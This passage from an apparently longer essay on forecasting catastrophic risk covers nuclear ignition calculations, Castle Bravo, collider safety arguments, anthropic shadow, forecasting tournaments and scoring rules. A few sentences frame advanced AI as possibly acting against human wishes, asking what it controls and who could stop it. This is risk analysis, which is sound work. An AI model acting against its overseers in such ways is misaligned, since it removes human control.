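During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, some physicists worried that an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to make the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists could not approach this threshold in small steps, so they had to calculate whether a bomb would cross it.

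The best-known calculation is by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. It dates from 1946, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, so the people who approved the first bomb test in July 1945 must have relied on earlier work. The three physicists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. A fire can spread only if the gain is larger. Where they had no measurements, they assumed the most dangerous value, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react almost every time they hit each other hard enough. The losses were still larger at every temperature, though at a little over 100 billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times the gains.

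A factor of 1.6 is uncomfortably small, but there was a much larger margin in the amount of material needed. A bomb would have to split well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium to heat enough air to that temperature, even if all its energy went into the air, and the Nagasaki bomb split about one kilogram.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls the analysis fairly definitive but notes that its conclusion is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted more work done because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Countries have since exploded more than 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without igniting it, including a Soviet one of 50 megatons (the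 energy of 50 million tons of TNT).

### The bomb that was two and a half times too strong

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a new solid fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, produced 15 megatons. Its designers had expected 6 and thought anything from 4 to 8 was possible, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses very readily, and the designers had counted on this. They expected lithium-7, about 60 percent of the bomb's lithium, to be essentially inert. But the fast neutrons from fusion can also break lithium-7 apart, producing more tritium.

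The lithium-7 explanation may not be the full story. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) states that the exact reasons for the miscalculation remain classified. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, describe the popular account only as "oft reported", and Los Alamos National Laboratory lists a paper by them and three colleagues on the "Puzzle of the Castle Bravo Prediction". Still, Romeo, the next bomb in the series, supports the lithium-7 explanation. It used natural lithium, which is more than 90 percent lithium-7, and exceeded its original forecast by an even larger factor than Bravo did.

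The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives forecasts for the whole series, in megatons, from before and after Bravo:

| Test | Original forecast (range) | Forecast after Bravo (range) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Yankee | | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
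| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Only one of the five original ranges contained the result. Four of the five ranges revised after Bravo did, partly because the designers had learned from that test and partly because they had made the ranges much wider. Unlike Bravo, Koon yielded less than predicted, reportedly because neutrons from its first stage heated the fuel too early, another effect the forecast had missed.

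Bravo is notorious mainly for its fallout, which overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official American history, concludes that the fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on the yield. The cloud from Union, at 6.9 megatons, was not very different. Many other accounts blame Bravo's unexpected yield. The book reports that on February 18 the designers had sent the test's scientific leaders a much higher upper limit on the yield, which they did not expect the bomb to reach but wanted safety planners to allow for. The planners used the highest possible yield to protect staff and the most likely yield to protect equipment.

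On their account, the worst mistake was to treat one lucky result as a rule. Before Ivy Mike, a hydrogen bomb test in 1952, planners removed all their staff from the test atoll and put the people of the nearest inhabited atoll on a ship. They also asked scientists whether the explosion could cause a tsunami or cool the Earth. Mike produced 10.4 megatons, close to the 10 they had forecast, and surprisingly little fallout landed nearby. With less money available for the 1954 tests, the planners decided to do all they could to avoid evacuating anyone. But debris from Bravo, one of those tests, came down from the upper atmosphere much sooner than they expected.

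### What the Moon can tell us about a collider

In 1999, newspapers reported fears that a new particle accelerator in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might destroy the Earth. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical particles of an unusual kind of matter. If stable strangelets existed, carried a negative charge and formed in the collider, one might absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to reject the early steps of this scenario. Two groups of physicists also made an argument that relied less on theory: cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

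Kent explains why this is weaker evidence than it seems. Let *p* be the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet during its ten planned years. On the most cautious assumptions that one group considered, cosmic rays would have made about 100,000 times as many on the Moon as RHIC would make. The Moon's chance of surviving is then about

e^(−100,000*p*)

| Chance of disaster at RHIC | Chance that the Moon would have survived |
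| --- | --- |
| 1 (certain) | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 90 percent |

The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk but provides almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000, which amounts to 60,000 expected deaths with 6 billion people alive. Kent suspects that the physicists were misled by the extremely small first number in the right-hand column. In an earlier version of the calculation, the group had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

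The other group used the number of exploding stars to calculate that the risk over the ten years was at most 2 in 100 million, and wrote that RHIC would therefore be safe to run for 500 million years. But a risk of that size every ten years would add up to one expected disaster over 500 million years, with a 63 percent chance of at least one.

As Kent stresses, these figures are upper limits, and the real risk was exactly zero if current theory is right. After his criticism, the first group removed its reassuring comments and wrote that it found the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. Kent believed that the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

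The comparison with nature also relies on theory. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) cites a gap that Kent found in the comparison. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made at RHIC could do harm, while almost all those made in space would decay before they had any effect we could see.

The physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva had a similar difficulty with microscopic black holes. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so any black hole it created would keep moving and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC's beams meet head-on and might create one slow enough to stay. The reviewers therefore looked at white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the argument ultimately rested on eight stars, yet a committee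 at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, called the review "proof" of safety. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) states that its comparison with cosmic rays assumes special relativity, which is a very safe assumption but still part of the argument. Both colliders have since run for years without harm.

### How small is small enough?

Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, is the only decision-maker in these cases reported to have set a numerical limit on the risk. In an interview published by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, he said he would have stopped the bomb if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

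Kent could not find any calculation that would produce such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work on the bomb, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton regarded a risk of about that size as the most he could accept.

Kent compares several ways of setting a limit for an experiment like RHIC:

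| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid | about 1 in a billion per year |
| Fewer than one expected death | well below 1.6 in 10 billion |
| As strict as British rules on nuclear waste, scaled up to the world's population | well below 1 in 10^15 per year |
| The same, but counting future generations | well below 1 in 10^22 per year |

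These limits differ by a factor of 10 trillion, almost entirely because of moral judgments about what to count. Kent rejects the asteroid comparison because an unavoidable risk does not normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. The leader of CERN's panel thought it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability by the world's population. Kent accepts that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but that is different from showing that the risk is negligible. He proposes agreeing on a limit well in advance and involving experts who have no stake in the experiment.

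His proposal would be useful for AI too, but any argument about a new technology may be flawed, so it is unlikely to provide the certainty that the strictest limits require.

### What developers of AI do not have

The Chicago physicists' error was in a number they already knew they had to measure, and they found it by measuring as they built. At Bikini the designers had apparently left out a reaction, so their range of 4 to 8 megatons covered only the uncertainties they had thought of. An experiment on lithium-7 might have revealed the omission, if someone had seen a reason to do it, but more careful arithmetic would not have.

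In the growth model described earlier, the returns to research, *r*, have a threshold at 1, as *k* does. But Fermi could measure *k* on small piles and calculate its value for larger ones, because the physics of neutrons was the same in both. Nobody can yet do the same for *r*, and *r* concerns only speed. Researchers have no equation for predicting, from an AI system's measured properties, what it will try to do once it is far more capable.

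The argument about burning air worked because every fire, however it started, had to gain energy faster than it lost it. Some similar arguments apply to AI, such as those based on the speed of light, but no one has found an equally general condition that an AI must meet before it can do harm. We also have no equivalent of the Moon, because we know of no planet where a superintelligence has appeared and so cannot count how often things went well. Human intelligence is the closest natural example. It has appeared once and has been bad for many other species, but none of them designed or trained humans.

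Some of Fermi's methods carry over to AI better than the theory does. Developers can increase an AI's abilities in small steps and test it after each one, as Fermi did when he added layers to his pile, though this helps only if a small step cannot cause a large change in behavior. They can assume the worst value for anything they haven't measured. They can also look for something that would slow an AI's improvement enough for people to respond, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction. The time needed for experiments and chip production might do this, but AI developers don't know that it will, whereas Fermi's team knew about delayed neutrons before they started.

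### The failures nobody can record

All of these cases come from a world in which people survived. If a bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts. This is an observer selection effect, which means that people can only collect evidence from outcomes they survive.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described its consequences for estimates of risk in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe happens with probability *P* in some past period, and people exist afterward with probability *Q* if it happens and with certainty if it doesn't. Among the worlds that contain people, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is

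*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, the share is 9 percent. People who took their own history as a fair sample would think the catastrophe was more than five times rarer than it is. If *Q* is zero, their history never contains a catastrophe, whatever *P* is.

The effect weakens some arguments about colliders more than others. Kent discusses an old worry that a collider might make empty space itself collapse, which would destroy all ordinary matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had already caused many more such collisions without any collapse. But nobody could observe such a collapse in their own past. The evidence from exploding stars does not have this problem, because a distant star can be destroyed without killing the astronomers who watch it.

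In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the general conclusion, arguing that the missing catastrophes do not bias our estimates in the way that missing records usually do. One reason to think so comes from a familiar example in which a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty good shots, and they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, because his survival is much more likely if they did. In the same way, our existence may be evidence that catastrophes are rare.

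Suppose we think an experiment is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. If survival counts as evidence, surviving raises the probability that the experiment was harmless to 2/3. If we ignore survival because we could not have observed anything else, the probability stays at 1/2. I think the first answer is right for an experiment that happens while we are alive, since we existed beforehand and might have died. The right answer is less clear for catastrophes that would have prevented humans from evolving.

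But surviving once is informative only about large risks. Before the first atomic bomb test, someone might have thought the chance of igniting the atmosphere was equally likely to be zero or three in a million. After the test, they should have lowered their probability that the risk was three in a million only from 50 percent to 49.9999 percent.

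## How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Each of the physicists' forecasts concerned a single event, and nobody can judge a forecaster's skill from one event. To measure skill, researchers collect many forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. Most of the forecasts they have scored concerned events only months away, but one set from 1988 and 1997 covers 25 years, and several recent sets concern AI.

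### Keeping score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. About one in five of the events they call 20 percent likely should happen. To measure accuracy more fully, researchers usually use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

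Because the score squares each error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70 percent, but a worse score of 0.30 if they report 100 percent.

Calibration alone is a poor guide to skill. Suppose two out of ten countries go on to build nuclear weapons. One forecaster gives every country a 20 percent chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which countries are more likely to build weapons, and her average Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). Another gives 90 percent to the two that build weapons and 10 percent to the other eight. He is slightly too cautious, so his calibration is worse, but his average score is 0.01. Statisticians can split a Brier score into parts that measure calibration and how well the forecaster separates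 events that happen from events that don't.

The Brier score works badly for rare disasters. If a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance and another gave it a one-in-a-million chance, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them much more clearly, at 4.6 and 13.8.

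### A test over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated people to make long-range forecasts. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a 2024 paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports how accurate the forecasts were.

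Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the second group counted as experts on borders. Participants spent only about a minute on each country. The table compares their average Brier scores with those of a simple rule that gives every country the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

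| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: simple rule | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: simple rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On proliferation, experts averaged 0.034 across all periods and the others 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, and the experts' advantage came almost entirely from better identifying which countries were likely to get nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. For the 25-year period, experts had given such cases an average probability of 72 percent, and countries that stayed non-nuclear 9 percent. The others had given 52 and 13 percent. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear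 powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away.

Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. The experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors grew with each additional year about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than they understand why borders change. That is plausible, but luck is hard to rule out with only two topics and one period of history.

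Participants also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening at least once in *n* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the yearly chance stays constant, a 20 percent chance in five years becomes 36 percent in ten and 67 percent in 25. Likewise, a 1 percent risk each year becomes a 63 percent risk over a century. Most people who started at 10 percent or more later gave lower figures than this formula implies.

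The researchers chose questions about things that change slowly. To give forecasters a fair chance, they wanted topics on which between 5 and 25 percent of cases would change over 25 years. They attribute whatever skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their results are good evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast AI, which has changed enormously in five years.

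The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. Proliferation experts gave it an average of 5 percent over the next ten years, and the others gave it 13 percent. There was no war, so the experts scored better. If a war had broken out in those ten years, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 for the 10- and 25-year forecasts together, compared with 0.73 for the others. We can't tell from the one history we have whether the experts were right that the risk was low or the world was lucky.

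### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Few studies test the accuracy of long-range forecasts, partly because most old forecasts cannot be scored. Luke Muehlhauser searched for collections of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, to help the grant-maker Open Philanthropy decide how much to rely on its own long-range forecasts. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from these collections.

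Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but it could not have held an ordinary conversation, and nobody can say whether the forecaster would have counted it as one. By contrast, we can score a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was somewhat too high, since the true figure was about 370.

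Even precise forecasts can be difficult to check. In 1980, someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. To score this forecast, we have to decide where each city ends, and the researchers who tried to score it found no source with figures for exactly the year 2000.

Most forecasters also left out how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, their confidence was exactly right if they gave each prediction a 50 percent chance, but far too high if they gave each one 90 percent. We also can't tell whether correct forecasts took any skill without a simple rule to compare them with. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent studies had ever checked their forecasts. Tetlock's later tournaments avoided most of these problems, but their questions usually covered one to six months, so the superforecasters earned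 their reputation on forecasts much shorter than the long-range ones discussed here.

Sarma and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predicted dates for AI in the 2010s. They could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. This is a good reason not to give a date much weight just because an expert chose it. It does not show that the current dates are wrong, because a correct forecast can look just like a failed one until its date arrives.

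### A tournament on catastrophic risks

The largest attempt to improve long-range forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. The organizers paid them for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

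By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions concerned tests of AI ability: competition mathematics, multiple-choice exams, reading long texts and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent chance, and experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3 percent and experts at 8.6 percent.

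Those four results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything, so anyone who was wrong about one test was likely to be wrong about the others. The forecasters were not generally pessimistic about technology, and they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters' median forecast for its 2024 price was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

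Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

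The organizers hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. They found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views about long-term risk, so the record so far supports neither the most worried forecasters nor the least worried.

A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament's report as finding surprisingly high agreement between the people most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two sides make similar forecasts, the results are weak evidence about which side is more accurate. Suppose one side gives each of 38 independent events a 30 percent chance, the other gives 25 percent, and 11 of the events happen. This outcome is only about 1.15 times as likely on the first side's forecasts as on the second's. We would need far more questions, or questions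 on which the two sides disagree more, to learn which side to believe.

### How likely did they think disaster was?

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. A post by Hadshar, written with the institute, gives the median estimates for AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
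| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9 percent and the chance of extinction at 1 percent. Experts across the tournament's subjects put those chances at 20 and 6 percent.

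Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive don't explain most of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which participants assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human workers, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, so the experts' figure was still six times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that discussion didn't close the gap either, and that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

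There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks. The format of the question can also affect the estimates. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the format would affect tournament participants less, because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities.

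Waiting will not settle the disagreement about extinction, even if people survive to score the forecasts. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 percent chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts gave it a 97 percent chance, so that outcome would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

### The record up to late 2026

Later forecasts of AI have been better in some respects. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

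| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert standard) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
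| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, but the forecasts of revenue and public concern were much worse. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI found that even people who expected revenue to triple from the correct figure would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Survey respondents as a group gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", but OpenAI did raise it. As in the tournament, beliefs about the longer term did not predict accuracy. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected it later.

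Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts in October. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

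The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

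Todd had publicly argued for fast progress, chose which forecasts to include, and made some of his own predictions informally, so his overall ranking of the groups is only a rough guide. But the individual results are easy to check, and they are consistent with the tournament's results. He also lists forecasts that came true, such as the widespread view that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. He thinks his main mistake was to assume that progress would slow partway to its pre-2024 rate. He thinks only his forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

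The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions about AI every month, had a similar surprise while one of its surveys was still open. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question was about the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

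The panel also forecast AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), which can easily be misreported as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

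Small changes in a question can also shift forecast dates by many years. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of this 69-year gap is reasonable because companies need time to adopt a technology, but different wordings of the same definition can also shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in a survey from the year before. Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as unreliable signals, but consider trends in computing power and investment fairly reliable. They add that forecasts can change what happens, for example by attracting money to AI, which makes the forecasts' accuracy harder to interpret.

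### From test scores to the first seconds

Someone who repeatedly and correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores has probably judged the pace of AI progress well. That judgment helps in estimating how soon a transition might begin, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens once the transition starts.

Benchmarks have a maximum score, so two systems that solve every problem on FrontierMath both score 100 percent, even if one is far more capable. The highest possible average on RE-Bench is about 1.8, and Epoch AI found that some people had forecast scores above that. New, harder tests can extend the range, but no one has a record of predicting scores on tests that don't exist yet.

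Good forecasts of scores also depend heavily on trends continuing, while people who disagree about takeoff disagree about whether the trend will change. In the growth model described earlier, if the first doubling of research takes 100 days, the second takes 87 days under assumptions that lead to an explosion and 115 under assumptions that don't. Forecasters on opposite sides could therefore make nearly the same predictions for the next few months and score equally well. The no-change rule has an even better record. Every year since 1966, it would have correctly predicted that superintelligence would not arrive in the next twelve months, and it will be wrong only when superintelligence is less than a year away.

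A benchmark score measures how well an AI does a task that someone has set, but a forecast of the first seconds of superintelligence has to cover what the AI would choose to do, which may be something nobody asked for. In 2025, forecasters who predicted most benchmark scores fairly well still underestimated by half how much money the same systems would earn. Predicting the behavior of a much more capable system from benchmark scores requires a larger extrapolation, and nobody has data on it.

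The proliferation experts had a better guide than a trend. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions may account for most of their success: whether a country had an active weapons program, whether it felt its existence was under threat, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. Forecasters can ask similar questions about an AI, such as what its goals are, what it controls and who could stop it. But by 1997 the experts could learn which questions mattered from countries that had built the bomb and others that had given up trying, while AI forecasters have no such cases because no one has yet seen an AI become superintelligent.

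## Can a forecast be judged before its answer is known?

People learn which forecasters to trust by comparing their forecasts with what happened. With superintelligence, that comparison may come decades too late or not at all. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to make people forecast carefully and to identify those who do.

### Why rewards for accuracy stop working

A long delay is enough to make a reward nearly worthless. If money earns 5 percent interest a year, a promise of $100 in 75 years is worth about $2.60 today, and few people would spend a week on research for that.

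Extinction causes a stranger problem. Suppose a tournament promises a forecaster $100 × (1 − *f*²) if humanity survives until 2100, where *f* is the probability of extinction that she reports. This is the payment that the Brier score would suggest. If humanity dies out, nobody pays her. If she privately believes that the chance of extinction is *p*, she can expect

(1 − *p*) × $100 × (1 − *f*²)

This is largest when *f* is zero, whatever *p* is. Someone who thinks extinction is 90 percent likely still earns the most by reporting that it can't happen.

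One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in exchange for a promise to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. But those terms amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5 percent interest above inflation. Someone who needed cash might accept them, so the bet is weak evidence of what either side believes.

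Other forecasts never get an answer even if everyone survives. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of a rule requiring face masks in a pandemic. A country either adopts the rule or doesn't, so nobody sees how many people would have died otherwise. Comparing forecasts of deaths with and without the rule doesn't show its effect either, because governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is going badly. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still expect more deaths in futures where the rule exists. Forecasts of whether a pause in AI development would make people safer have the same problem.

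*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. It proposes adding "intersubjective" measures, which score people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments.

### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring is one such measure. The organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two separate teams and ask both the same question. The closer a person's forecast is to the other team's median, the more that person earns. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth should therefore try to get near the truth too.

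Karger and colleagues use an imaginary contest to show why forecasters' expectations of one another matter. Three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They can write zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because if two people write the same number, the third loses by writing a different one. But if everyone knows that at least one person always does the serious modeling, and that it leads everyone who does it to the same answer, the others can win only by doing it too.

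Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on June 30. They offered one group $100 prizes for the most accurate forecasts, another group prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group prizes awarded at random. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the group paid for accuracy, −0.52 for the group paid for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group. The first two scores were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave around their best guesses, the group paid for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy, at −0.51 against −0.61.

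So people who think a good panel is trying to find the truth will try to find it too. The experiment can't show that a panel would find the truth about 2100, since every question resolved within four weeks. In a further study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the teams' recommendations look sound in hindsight.

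The method discourages forecasters from using private information. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't should leave it out, because using it would only move her away from their median. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. That works for an obscure article but not for the results of an unreleased AI model, which outsiders can't find, so an employee who had seen them would still score better by ignoring them.

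The method also can't detect an error that both teams share. If everyone writes 1 percent when 10 percent would have been reasonable, everyone earns the full reward. Karger and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that each person's information is unbiased, so that individual errors tend to cancel, but forecasts of AI progress have mostly been wrong in the same direction.

Finally, people may agree on something other than the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the method in terms of a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. The most accurate answer can be a Schelling point, but so can a round number or a widely reported estimate, such as the 3 percent chance of extinction that AI experts gave in the Persuasion Tournament.

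### Answers that are more common than expected

The psychologist Drazen Prelec published a different method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. A person who chose answer *k* then receives the score

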